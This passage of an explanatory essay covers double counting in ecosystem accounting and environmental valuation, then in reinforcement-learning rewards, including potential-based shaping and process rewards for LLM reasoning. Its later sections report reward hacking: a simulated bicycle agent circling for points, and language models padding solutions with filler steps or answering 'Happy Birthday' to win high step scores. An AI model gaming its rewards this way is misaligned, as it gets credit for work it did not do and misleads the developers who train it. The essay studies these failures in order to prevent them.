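P_N = [(∂A/∂N) ÷ (∂A/∂M)] × P_M = (0.125 ÷ 2) × 16 = 1

A fish in the lake adds one-sixteenth as much to the catch as a day in a boat does, so it is worth one-sixteenth as much.

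If a lake gains fish, economists could define the change in the service as the extra fish in the lake, the resulting extra catch, or its value in money. Boyd and Banzhaf found all three definitions in a standard text on valuation and chose the first. If anglers quadruple their boat-days to 100, the catch doubles to 200, but the lake still has 400 fish, so nature is providing no more than before. With prices held fixed from year to year, an account based on the fish population would correctly show no change.

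Even so, the line isn't always easy to draw. Boyd and Banzhaf say at one point that the crops and livestock on the Millennium list fit their definition, but later they reject managed harvests as a measure of ecosystem services because farmers put so much labor and machinery into them. Their own rule supports the second answer. For a farm, they would instead count things like soil quality, available water and pollinators.

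### Green GDP and the ecosystem services index

Boyd and Banzhaf describe two totals an accountant might want. Green GDP is ordinary GDP plus the things people enjoy directly from nature without paying for them. An ecosystem services index covers everything nature contributes, including to goods people buy.

The difference appears when some of the fish are sold. Suppose a commercial fleet on a second lake sells fish worth 500 to households. Of that value, 200 comes from the fish population and 300 from the boats and crews. The anglers on the first lake still spend 400 on boat hire and get another 400 in value from the fish there.

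| | GDP | Green GDP | Ecosystem services index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish that households buy | 500 | 500 | |
| Fish population in the commercial lake | | | 200 |
| Anglers' boat hire | 400 | 400 | |
| Fish population in the anglers' lake | | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 900 | 1,300 | 600 |

The fish population in the commercial lake is intermediate in green GDP because its value of 200 is already part of the 500 that households pay at the shop. It is final in the index because it is the last thing nature contributes before people add boats and labor. The fish in the anglers' lake are final in both.

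Each total counts everything in it once, but adding the index to GDP counts the commercial fish population twice. The sum is 1,500, which is 200 more than green GDP. To get green GDP from this sum, the accountant must subtract whatever nature contributes to goods already in GDP. Nobody should add the $33 trillion to the world's GNP either, because, as Costanza and colleagues point out, part of it was already in GNP.

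### Final for whom?

A lake's water quality can be final for one person and intermediate for another. Boyd and Banzhaf treat it as intermediate for anglers, because the fish already reflect its effect on the fishing. For a household that drinks from the same lake, water quality is final, because it determines whether the household needs to boil the water or drill a well.

If both anglers and households use the lake, the account should include the water for the households and the fish for the anglers. The water's value then enters the total twice, once directly and once as part of the value of the fish. This isn't double counting, because the two groups benefit in different ways. It would be double counting to also add what clean water is worth to the anglers for supporting the fish, because the value of the fish already includes that.

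In 2011 the economist Robert Johnston and the ecologist Marc Russell turned this idea into a test. The test is whether a particular kind of beneficiary would pay for more of something if everything else the ecosystem provides stayed the same. An angler wouldn't pay for more insects in the lake if the number and size of the fish did not change, so the insects are intermediate. The same angler might well pay for clearer water with the same fish, because a clear lake is nicer to spend the day at. Boyd and Banzhaf also count clarity and smell as services to anglers, because they affect the experience.

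This is the drug company's test of two compounds with the same financial return, except that Johnston and Russell make it explicit that the answer depends on who is choosing. The test also assumes that people know what they are getting. Sinha, Ringold and colleagues (2018), in *Using a final ecosystem goods and services approach to support policy analysis*, illustrate the difficulty with acid rain. Cleaner air makes a lake less acidic, which increases the number of fish, which anglers value. Most anglers don't know how a change in pH, the measure of acidity, would affect the fishing. If a survey asks them to value that change, they have to guess its effect on the fish and then value their guess. If the survey asks about the fish instead, ecologists can estimate the effect of the change in pH.

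Sinha and colleagues then examined seven valuation studies, most of them about water quality in lakes and rivers, to see whether they had valued things that people could recognize and scientists could measure. Some had not, often because the data did not exist. The researchers also wanted each study to include everything that matters to the people affected. A study that measures only fish will miss part of what anglers gain from a policy that also improves the scenery, so counting only final services can cause undercounting if the economist leaves some of them out.

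The US Environmental Protection Agency classifies final ecosystem goods and services by beneficiary. Each entry combines a type of environment with a type of user, and the 2013 version has 338 entries in 21 categories. "Fresh water" is too vague to be one entry. A farmer who irrigates from a stream needs to know the water's volume and saltiness during the growing season. Someone who drinks from the stream needs to know about germs and poisons. A steel mill that uses it for cooling depends on its volume and temperature. Identifying the user therefore helps scientists decide what to measure and accountants decide what to count.

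### Do economists need one classification?

Fisher and colleagues define "service" more broadly than Boyd and Banzhaf do, to include any aspect of an ecosystem that people use, even indirectly. Under their definition, nutrient cycling is an intermediate service, clean water is a final service, and drinking the water is a benefit. They avoid double counting by adding up only the benefits.

Much of this disagreement is about words, since both methods keep nutrient cycling out of the sum, but the choice does affect the numbers. If the anglers' benefit is the catch, it is worth 800, half of which comes from the boats. An official who wants to know what the lake itself contributes must then subtract the cost of the boats, which Boyd and Banzhaf's method already does. Ojea and colleagues object that this method will underestimate the total benefit people get from an ecosystem. The 400 does leave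 out part of that total, but Boyd and Banzhaf designed the index to measure only nature's part.

The ecologist Ken Wallace also proposed in 2007 that economists should value only the end of each chain. Ojea and colleagues give the example of potable water, which Wallace counts as a service. He treats water and erosion regulation as processes that lead to it. Wallace sorted services by the human needs they meet, such as adequate resources and protection from disease.

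Costanza replied in 2008 that ecosystems are too complicated for one classification, so people need several. Fisher and colleagues agree, and choose the classification according to its purpose. The Millennium categories are good for teaching people how much they depend on nature. Someone managing a landscape may want to sort services by where the benefits go, since a forest on a slope protects the people below it, while bees help farms in every direction. A government concerned about poverty might prefer Wallace's list of needs. For a cost-benefit analysis, Fisher and colleagues recommend separating intermediate services, final services and benefits.

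Costanza's reply seems right about lists in general, but it doesn't weaken the case for a strict list when someone intends to add up the entries. A teacher can explain nutrient cycling, clean water and fishing without double counting, but an accountant who adds their values will count some value twice. Within any one total, the accountant has to use the same definition of "final" throughout.

### The UN's accounting standard

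National statisticians now have a common method for accounts of this kind. The UN Statistical Commission endorsed an experimental version in 2013, and in March 2021 it considered the final draft of *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting—Ecosystem Accounting* (United Nations, 2021), which became the standard. An earlier draft (United Nations, 2020) describes the central idea as using national accounting principles to combine data on ecosystems and the economy.

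The standard's answer to the problem of intermediate services is to record them and keep them out of the total. A draft chapter from the United Nations sets out a pair of supply and use tables, like those for wheat, flour and bread, except that ecosystems do the supplying. If a business, household or government uses a service, it is final. If another ecosystem uses it, it is intermediate. For the wetland and the anglers' lake, with some houses added that the wetland protects from floods, a combined version might look like this:

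| Service | Supplied by | Used by the lake | Used by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen removal (tonnes) | Wetland | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fish for angling (number) | Lake | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Flood protection (houses) | Wetland | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Each row has its own unit, so nobody can add up a column by mistake. Double counting becomes possible only when statisticians convert the rows into money. They can avoid it by totaling only the services that people use and leaving out the nitrogen removal. If they price the nitrogen removal, they can add its value to the wetland's output and subtract it from the lake's, and it will cancel as the sale of flour did.

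The standard has specific rules for services that could be recorded at more than one stage. *Environmental Inputs*, which quotes the published version, gives the example of grazing animals. Statisticians can record the ecosystem's contribution to the grass or to the livestock, but the quoted rule doesn't allow a separate entry for livestock when the grass is already in the account. Either choice could be reasonable, so without the rule statisticians in different offices might choose differently, and someone combining their figures would count the same pasture twice.

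### Processes left out of the total

Boyd and Banzhaf argue that an intermediate process can be very valuable even though nobody counts it separately, because its value is included in the final services. Leaving a wetland out of the total therefore shouldn't encourage people to drain it, since the account would show the resulting loss of fish.

This answer works well when the damage shows up quickly. Suppose instead that a developer drains the wetland now, and the number of fish stays at 400 for four years before falling permanently to 200. An index based on the fish would show no change for four years, and by then it might be too late to restore the wetland.

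Accountants handled a similar problem with the baker's oven by subtracting depreciation. Boyd and Banzhaf suggest doing the same for ecosystems, including parts that provide only intermediate services. If each fish in the lake is worth 1 a year, draining the wetland costs the anglers 200 a year from the fifth year on. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that future loss is worth about 3,300 today (200 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 1.05⁴). Subtracting 3,300 in the year of the drainage would clearly warn readers of the account, since the fish provide only 400 a year.

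But estimating this depreciation requires predicting how far the number of fish will fall. Boyd and Banzhaf acknowledge that this takes biological models, which existed for only some cases when they wrote, and they preferred to start by improving the measurement of current services. The models are likely to be least reliable where the potential losses are greatest. Fisher and colleagues note that some ecosystems hardly react to the loss of species until they reach a threshold, after which they can change abruptly. Others respond quickly to the loss of a single species, as when sea otters declined, the sea urchins that otters eat multiplied, and kelp forests collapsed. A model based on years when little changed could therefore put the depreciation close to zero.

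Boyd and Banzhaf don't count a forest's absorption of carbon as a final service, because the harm from climate change will appear elsewhere in the account, for example as smaller beaches. This avoids double counting only if the account includes those beaches. A country whose forests protect other countries' beaches, or beaches fifty years from now, would record no benefit from this in the current year.

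As the Queensland Government explains, the UN's standard has separate accounts for the area and condition of each type of ecosystem, which statisticians update over time. A government can use these accounts to see that a wetland is shrinking years before the fish decline, without giving the wetland any weight in the total. The developer of the boiler model could similarly record how often answers cite the manual without giving points for it.

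## Environmental values asked for one at a time

Suppose two polluted lakes are a short drive from a town. A typical household would pay 60 a year to have North Lake clean enough for swimming if South Lake stayed dirty, and 50 a year to have South Lake clean if North Lake stayed dirty. It would pay 80 a year to have both clean. The household only swims on summer weekends, so a second clean lake gives it more choice but not many more swims.

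An economist who asks about each lake separately and adds the answers gets 110, which is 30 more than the household would pay to have both clean. Counting only final services doesn't prevent this, because people swim in both lakes and neither lake helps to produce the other. The lakes are substitutes, so having one clean makes cleaning the other less valuable. Both answers are correct, but each applies only while the other lake is dirty, so adding them overstates the value of cleaning both.

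Let E(n, s) be the least the household must spend to be as well off as it is today, where n and s are 1 for a clean lake and 0 for a dirty one. If it now spends 30,000 a year, then E(0,0) = 30,000, E(1,0) = 29,940, E(0,1) = 29,950 and E(1,1) = 29,920. What the household would pay for a cleanup is the amount by which E falls. If North Lake comes first, the total is

[E(0,0) − E(1,0)] + [E(1,0) − E(1,1)] = 60 + 20 = 80

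The middle term cancels, just as the price of flour did in the bread chain. Adding the separate answers gives

[E(0,0) − E(1,0)] + [E(0,0) − E(0,1)] = 60 + 50 = 110

Here nothing cancels, because both answers start from two dirty lakes.

### Too many projects pass

A 1981 presidential order required US agencies to show that the benefits of major regulations outweighed their costs. In *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, Hoehn and Randall (1985) objected that analysts usually split a large policy into parts, often gave the parts to different research teams, and added up the results.

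Suppose cleaning either lake would cost the household 45 a year. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because the cleanups are worth 60 and 50 when valued separately. But the two together cost 90 and are worth only 80, so approving both leaves the household 10 worse off. Cleaning only North Lake would leave it 15 better off. Hoehn and Randall made this argument in 1989 in *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test*.

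The problem also arises with goods less alike than two lakes. A household may enjoy a clean lake and a quiet street in separate ways, but once it has paid for the lake, it has less money left and will pay a little less for the street. Hoehn and Randall prove that this happens whenever the goods make separate contributions to well-being that add up. The opposite error can occur when people use two goods together. A clean lake and a footpath to it may each be worth little alone, so the separate values add up to too little. This happens only if the benefit of having both outweighs the competition for the household's money.

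Hoehn and Randall prove that errors like these build up over many projects rather than cancel out. They assume that analysts can always find another proposal that, valued alone, is worth at least some fixed amount ε more than it costs. The sum of the separate values then grows without limit, while what people could give up in exchange is limited. If a household has 30,000 a year and every proposal seems to bring it a net gain of at least 10, then after 3,000 proposals the claimed gains exceed everything it has. The proof doesn't show how much earlier the overstatement begins, but with the two lakes it begins at the second project.

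In an air quality case, Hoehn and Randall found that valuing each component separately overstated the total benefit by about 35 percent and the value of some components by more than 400 percent.

Adding up separate valuations overstates the benefit of improvements, but it understates damage. Suppose both lakes are clean and a factory would ruin both. If we ignore the difference between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to lose it, losing South Lake alone costs the household 20, because it can still swim in North Lake. Losing North Lake alone costs it 30. The separate losses add up to 50, but losing both lakes costs 80.

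Ignoring substitution may still not be the largest error in a valuation. The National Research Council's *Valuing Ecosystem Services* (2005) concludes that economists are much more likely to undervalue ecosystems than to overvalue them, mainly because they leave out benefits. That is a good reason not to cut every total on principle, but it doesn't help someone choosing between the lakes, because a benefit omitted elsewhere won't correct the figure of 50 for South Lake.

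### Rescue equipment in Vancouver

The example so far has assumed that the household knows exactly what each lake is worth to it. Real people may not know, and for many environmental goods economists can only estimate the value by asking them. Surveys that ask people what they would pay for something are called contingent valuation.

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, reported a telephone survey of people in greater Vancouver. The interviewers asked one group what they would pay for a long list of environmental services, including wilderness, parks, clean air and water, and preparation for disasters. They then asked the group how much of that amount should go to disaster preparation, and how much of that share should go to rescue equipment and staff. A second group started with disaster preparation, and a third heard only about rescue equipment and staff. Bishop (2018),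 in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, gives the average answers:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparation | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

Respondents valued rescue equipment at $123 when asked about it alone, but at $14 as part of the full list. Kahneman and Knetsch called such values "demonstrably arbitrary". Economists call the difference an embedding effect, because the smaller good is embedded in the larger one.

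Substitution could explain some of that drop, because people who are also getting cleaner air and more parks have less reason to spend on rescue equipment. The similar amounts that each group offered for whatever it heard about first are much harder to explain. The averages suggest that wilderness, parks, clean air and everything else on the list add only $13 to the value of rescue equipment. The true difference could be larger, since the groups were different people, but the medians didn't differ significantly either.

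Kahneman and Knetsch argued that people were paying for moral satisfaction, which they can get from supporting a small good cause as well as a large one. Bishop thinks this mixes up two ideas. If people really enjoy contributing, that enjoyment is a benefit and belongs in the total. If they name large sums because it feels good and costs nothing, the answers are worthless, but Bishop finds little evidence that this causes embedding. Similar effects appear in experiments where people buy ordinary private goods with real money. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results generally didn't fit the moral explanation either. This only partly defends the surveys, because economists can't add up inconsistent answers, whatever causes them.

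Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, argue that economists should expect the value of a good to depend on its place in a sequence, and that the effect can be large even for ordinary goods. In the demand figures they use, doubling the price of clothing raises the demand for food by only 8 percent, so the two seem to be weak substitutes. Yet the same figures imply that giving a household 1 percent more clothing lowers what it would pay for extra food by about 2.6 percent.

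Carson and Hanemann accept that people should pay at least as much for a package as for one of its parts, and report that most surveys find some increase in offers as the package gets larger. Critics often cite a survey in which people offered about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. They point out that the survey described even the largest number as about 2 percent of the population, so people thinking in percentages would have seen little difference. When Hanemann and Felipe Vasquez later repeated the survey with 1 percent and 10 percent of the population, people offered significantly more for the larger number.

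A panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration took a middle position in 1993. According to Bishop, it regarded embedding as perhaps the most important internal argument against the reliability of these surveys. But it concluded that a survey could still provide useful information if it reminded people of substitutes and tested whether they would pay more for a larger environmental benefit.

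### An Oklahoma river and lake in four parts

People may offer more for a larger package and still give the wrong amounts. The adding-up test, which the economist Peter Diamond proposed in 1996, is a stricter check. One group values the first part of a package, a second group is told that the first part will be provided anyway and values the second part, and a third group values the whole. The first two averages should add up to the third, as 60 and 20 add up to 80 for the lakes.

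Carson and Hanemann doubt that people can take such a scenario seriously. They also give the example of a traveler who would pay $50 for a shabby hotel room, and who would pay $200 for a luxury room if already given the shabby one for free. To pass the test, the traveler must be willing to pay $250 for both rooms. That total fits the other two amounts, though it sounds odd because nobody needs two rooms. If having the shabby room is worth $50 and moving from there to the luxury room is worth another $200, the traveler should be willing to pay $250 for the luxury room alone. Adding the shabby room doesn't change that amount, so the traveler should also be willing to pay $250 for both, and the test holds.

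*An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015) applied the test to a survey that other economists had designed for a pollution case in Oklahoma. The survey described a program that would treat a river and a lake with alum, a chemical, to speed their recovery from poultry-waste pollution. According to the survey wording reproduced in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"* (Whitehead, 2017), the full program would restore the river in about 10 years instead of 50 and the lake in about 20 instead of 60.

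Desvousges and colleagues divided the program into four steps. The first covered the river. The second restored the lake in 50 years instead of 60, and the other two cut that to 20. A different group valued each step, and a fifth group valued the whole program. Whitehead (2017) repeated the calculation in *A Comment on "Reply to 'On the adequacy of scope test results'"* and got $610 for the four steps combined and $201 for the whole program.

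Whitehead argues that this wasn't a real adding-up test. The later groups were never told that they had paid for the earlier steps, so their answers were more like the separate values of 60 and 50, whose sum should exceed the value of the whole. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020), in *Reply to Whitehead*, counter that respondents were told about the earlier improvements, and that the missing payments were too small to matter. They seem to be right about the improvements, because people valuing the second step read that the river would recover in 10 years anyway. They also point out that if a sum larger than the whole counts as a pass, a survey whose answers barely respond to the size of the program will always pass.

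Whitehead's criticism of the data is more convincing. Each respondent said yes or no to one of six prices, and only 172 people valued the whole program, which is fewer than 30 per price. More of them said yes at $80 (69 percent) than at $45 (61 percent). With other statistical methods, Whitehead found no significant difference between the value of the whole program and the sum of the values of its parts in two of three comparisons. Desvousges and colleagues reply that one of these results depends on assuming that some people would pay a negative amount. The other adds up medians, which generally doesn't give the median of the total. They also found instances of the share of yes answers rising with price in 12 of 15 datasets from Whitehead's own surveys.

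In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) admits one statistical mistake but stands by the conclusion, because a better method gives a margin of error for the value of the whole program that is wide enough to include the sum of the values of its parts. A margin that wide is poor evidence that the values add up, and mostly shows that the survey's estimate was imprecise. The problem may be more general, since Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that the standard yes-or-no question can give imprecise and unreliable estimates. Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Whitehead says that BP funded Desvousges and colleagues to discredit such surveys after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Whitehead worked for the state of Florida on estimating the damage from the same spill.

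### Valuing the whole package first

Hoehn and Randall show that two methods give the right total. An economist can ask what people would pay for the whole package, or ask about each item in a stated order, telling people which improvements are already in place. Both methods give 80 for the lakes. Neither corrects the total if people give nearly the same answer whatever the interviewer describes.

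Asking about the whole first prevents the overstatement but doesn't reveal which parts are worth having. If each lake costs 45 to clean, cleaning both costs 90, which is more than their combined value of 80, although cleaning North Lake alone would be worthwhile. Dividing the 80 between the lakes doesn't show which are worth cleaning, because South Lake's share could reasonably be anything from 20 to 50.

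Each item's value depends on its place in the stated order. If North Lake comes first, it passes with a value of 60 and South Lake then fails with 20, which is the best result. If South Lake comes first, it passes with 50 and North Lake then fails with 30, so the household gains 5 instead of 15. Whoever sets the order can therefore influence which lake gets cleaned, a power Carson and Hanemann compare to that of a committee chair who controls the agenda. The economist could avoid this problem by valuing every possible package, but ten projects make 1,024 packages, counting the one with no projects.

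Boyd and Krupnick (2013), in *Using Ecological Production Theory to Define and Select Environmental Commodities*, focus on how to describe the items. They advise economists to work out how an ecosystem produces the results people care about, which they call endpoints, and then ask about those. Sinha and colleagues would likewise ask anglers about fish instead of pH. For example, a survey should describe less severe floods instead of acres of wetland. It should describe the number of fish in a river instead of the number killed by a power plant's water intake, because anglers care about the fish that remain.

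Survey descriptions also need to be specific. Boyd and Krupnick would rather call water "fishable" than report its dissolved oxygen, but they would prefer to tell people which fish can live in it. If a survey calls water dangerous to health, one person may imagine a rash and another an early death.

Asking people to value only endpoints prevents an economist from counting a wetland again on top of the fish it supports, but it doesn't correct for substitution. Two clean lakes are both endpoints, and because one can partly substitute for the other, adding their separate values of 60 and 50 would still be wrong even if the lakes were described better.

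None of these economists studied AI rewards, but choosing weights one criterion at a time seems likely to carry a similar risk. A developer might assign 2 points to a labeled diagram of the boiler and 2 points to a written description of each valve, each time imagining an answer without the other. An answer with both would earn 4 points, even if the developer thinks the second adds almost nothing to the first.

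## A simulated bicycle and rewards for progress

A reward can also count the same thing twice over time if the program being trained can earn points for it, undo it and earn the points again. In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). The program learned by trial and error, shifting toward actions that had brought more reward.

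A program that rides at random will hardly ever reach a distant goal, so a reward for arriving gives it little to learn from. Researchers often add smaller rewards along the way, called shaping. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function had encouraged this.

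Suppose the goal is 1,000 meters away and the program earns 1 point for every meter the bicycle gets closer. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 meters takes the bicycle about 60 meters toward the goal, earning 60 points, and then 60 meters back, with no penalty. After 17 laps, the bicycle is back where it started and the program has 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would earn by riding straight to the goal.

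The program has earned points for the same 60 meters of progress 17 times. A large bonus for arriving wouldn't solve this if the ride had no time limit, because the program could earn more than any bonus by riding more laps. But if the program also lost 1 point for every meter it moved away, each lap would earn 60 − 60 = 0, and the straight ride would still earn 1,000.

### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. Let s be the state the program is in, such as the bicycle's position, speed and tilt. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, for example a higher one the closer the bicycle is to the goal. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it gets an extra reward of

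γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t moves from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives now.

Over a ride of three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel however long the ride. If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of the ride, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The program doesn't choose where it starts, so this amount is the same whatever it does, and the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best.

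In a lecture on the theorem, Klassen gives an example without discounting. A bicycle moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point for each move and earning 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point, so the program can always score higher by delaying its arrival. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 with each position toward the goal, a move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as without a bonus.

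*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that the cancellation requires the bonus to use the same discount as the rest of the reward and the potential to be zero at the end. Without the discount in the bonus, a program can gain reward by going in a loop. Suppose the discount, γ, is 0.9 and a program moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 10, then back. If the designer leaves γ out of the bonus, the program gains 10 and then loses 10 one move later, which is discounted to 9, for a net bonus of 1. If the designer includes γ, the program gains 9 and then loses 10, which is again discounted to 9, for a net bonus of 0.

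The theorem also holds when actions have uncertain results. Let Q(s, a) be the most the program can expect to earn from state s if it starts with action a. That equals the expected reward R for the next move plus the discounted value of the best action after it:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding γΦ(s′) and subtracting it again inside the brackets, gives

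Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for a program that receives the bonus, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The bonus lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it can't change which action is best there. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

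Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the environment, any extra reward that doesn't have this form could make a worse policy look best. Other bonuses can still be safe in particular environments. On a track where the bicycle can't turn around, for example, rewarding each meter of progress would be safe because the program could cover each meter only once.

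If the bonus doesn't change the best policy, its only use is to help the program find that policy sooner. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if Φ(s) equaled the most the program could earn from s. The best action in every state would then have an expected reward of zero, and any worse action would have a negative one, so the program could recognize a mistake from the next reward alone. In practice, designers have to guess Φ, and a bad guess leaves the best policy unchanged but could make it harder to find.

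### Potentials and value added

Terms cancel here as they do in the bread chain, but the total means something different. The producers' shares of value added sum to the final price of the bread, which is what accountants want to measure. The potential-based bonuses sum to a constant that no choice affects, so there is no final value to divide. Ng and colleagues designed them this way so that the total wouldn't affect which choices are best.

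This makes Φ much easier to choose than a price. A designer can get Φ wrong without changing what the program should do, whereas a wrong invoice makes the measured value added wrong. A designer who wants progress to count for its own sake can keep the potential at the end instead of setting it to zero. The bonuses then divide a final value among the stages, as value added does, and they change the objective.

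### Language models and extra steps

A language model usually solves a math problem in a series of written steps. A process reward model scores each step, so training can reward good reasoning before the final answer. People can label the steps it learns from, but this is expensive. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead used a model to continue each partial solution eight times, and labeled a step correct if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

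They then trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on a reward that added the step scores to a reward for a correct final answer. Each step scored from 0 to 1 and a correct answer had a weight of 5, so a correct answer was worth about as much as five good steps. The model could get a higher reward by writing many steps.

In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which contained no mathematics but scored above 0.9. It then wrote single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146.42.

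The low scores on those last steps didn't help, because even a step worth 0.12 raises the sum. Adding up the scores also double counts, as adding up sales in the bread chain does. Each score rates the solution up to that point, so a filler step gets credit again for the correct work before it.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. One was to clip the scores, so that a step scoring above a chosen threshold gets a reward of 0 and a step scoring below it loses the difference. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a filler step that scores 0.2 gets a reward of -0.6.

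Their other fix rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last step gets nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. If the steps before the last score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their rewards are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and the total would stay the same if the model inserted ten filler steps after the first.

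This is the reverse of a potential-based bonus, which would subtract the earlier score from the later one. When the training program updates a step, it adds up the rewards from that step onward, and the later scores cancel, leaving only the step's own score. A high score is deducted from the previous step's reward. Each step is therefore credited with its own score only once, and later steps can't add to it.

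The table gives the resulting accuracy on a standard set of math problems, MATH:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers + sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers + clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answers + differences between scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answers + clipped scores and differences | 31.4% |

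The 11.2 percent is from early in training, before the model got even worse. Both fixes prevented the damage, but the best combination beat the reward for correct answers by less than one percentage point. For one of the larger models, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, it did slightly worse (76.0 against 76.4 percent).

Simpler remedies for padding are less reliable. Gao and colleagues added pointless steps to correct solutions and found that the padded version could still outscore the original when they subtracted a fixed amount per step or divided the total by the number of steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses the share of correct steps, and warns that a model may still write too many steps. If one step in four is wrong, the share is 0.75, and adding two easy, needless steps raises it to 5 out of 6, or 0.83. A penalty applies only when a solution has more than 1.5 times as many steps as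 the reference, so it would not apply to this six-step solution if the reference had four steps.

### The lowest score instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest step score. If the steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the solution scores 0.2. In training, the worst step and every step before it receive this value, and the steps after it receive nothing. An extra step can't raise the lowest score. People already used the lowest score to pick the best of several finished solutions, and Cheng and colleagues argued that training should optimize the same score.

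They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 percent on five math benchmarks before training. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30 percent. The sum rewarded planning solutions without carrying them out, because planning steps scored well and attempts at a solution risked mistakes. When the lowest step score was used instead, the average rose to 49.3 percent, slightly above the 48.3 percent from rewarding correct answers alone.

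The best result, 53.3, came from using the lowest score everywhere and also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems. That is 5 points higher than the result from rewarding correct answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from a single benchmark, AMC23. The evidence that using the lowest score prevents a collapse is much stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model.

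It also creates the opposite incentive, to write very little, because every further step is another chance to make a mistake. After about 270 training steps on step scores alone, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads a solution from the beginning and has no information about whether anything will follow. Checking some of the final answers stopped this.

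*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists padding and using too few steps among the common ways models exploit such rewards. A wrong solution can also score well because each step reads well. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by subtracting the average step-based score of the wrong answers from each wrong answer's score. Steps that read well then can't raise the average score of the wrong answers, although training can still favor some wrong answers over others.

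### Paying agents for progress

Several systems from 2026 use potentials again. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards a coding agent for changes in a potential that rises when the agent opens relevant files or repairs tests. Reading the same file again earns nothing, and an agent that breaks something to repair it loses reward for the damage before earning any for the repair. This prevents loops like the bicycle's. *SWE-MILE* concludes that it also naturally prevents reward hacking, meaning ways of earning reward without doing the task, but an agent could still raise the potential by passing a poorly written test.

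*SHAPE* (2026) uses a potential that estimates how close a partial solution is to being right, and a discount that depends on length. The system improves results on several benchmarks while using fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. If the length-dependent discount differs from the discount in the rest of the reward, the bonuses won't cancel exactly, and the remainder may partly explain the shorter answers.

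Other designers keep the potential at the end. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model's score for the reasoning so far as the potential, starting from zero. The bonuses then add up to the score of the finished answer, so nobody has to score the intermediate steps. But the theorem requires this sum to be constant, and here it differs between answers. It therefore acts as one more component of the reward, with a weight somebody has to choose.

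Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, make the same change on purpose. They train agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged database, where an untrained model almost always fails. If the model makes eight attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, all eight fail 66 percent of the time. Every attempt then has the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

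Their potential measures how much of the task the agent has completed, from 0 to 1, by comparing its files with a hidden correct version. The reward for a whole attempt is

R = 1 if the attempt passes (otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

The second term is the sum of the changes in Φ along the way, so each stage earns what it added, as in value-added accounting. The reward for a failed attempt now depends on how far it got. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so no failed attempt can outrank a successful one.

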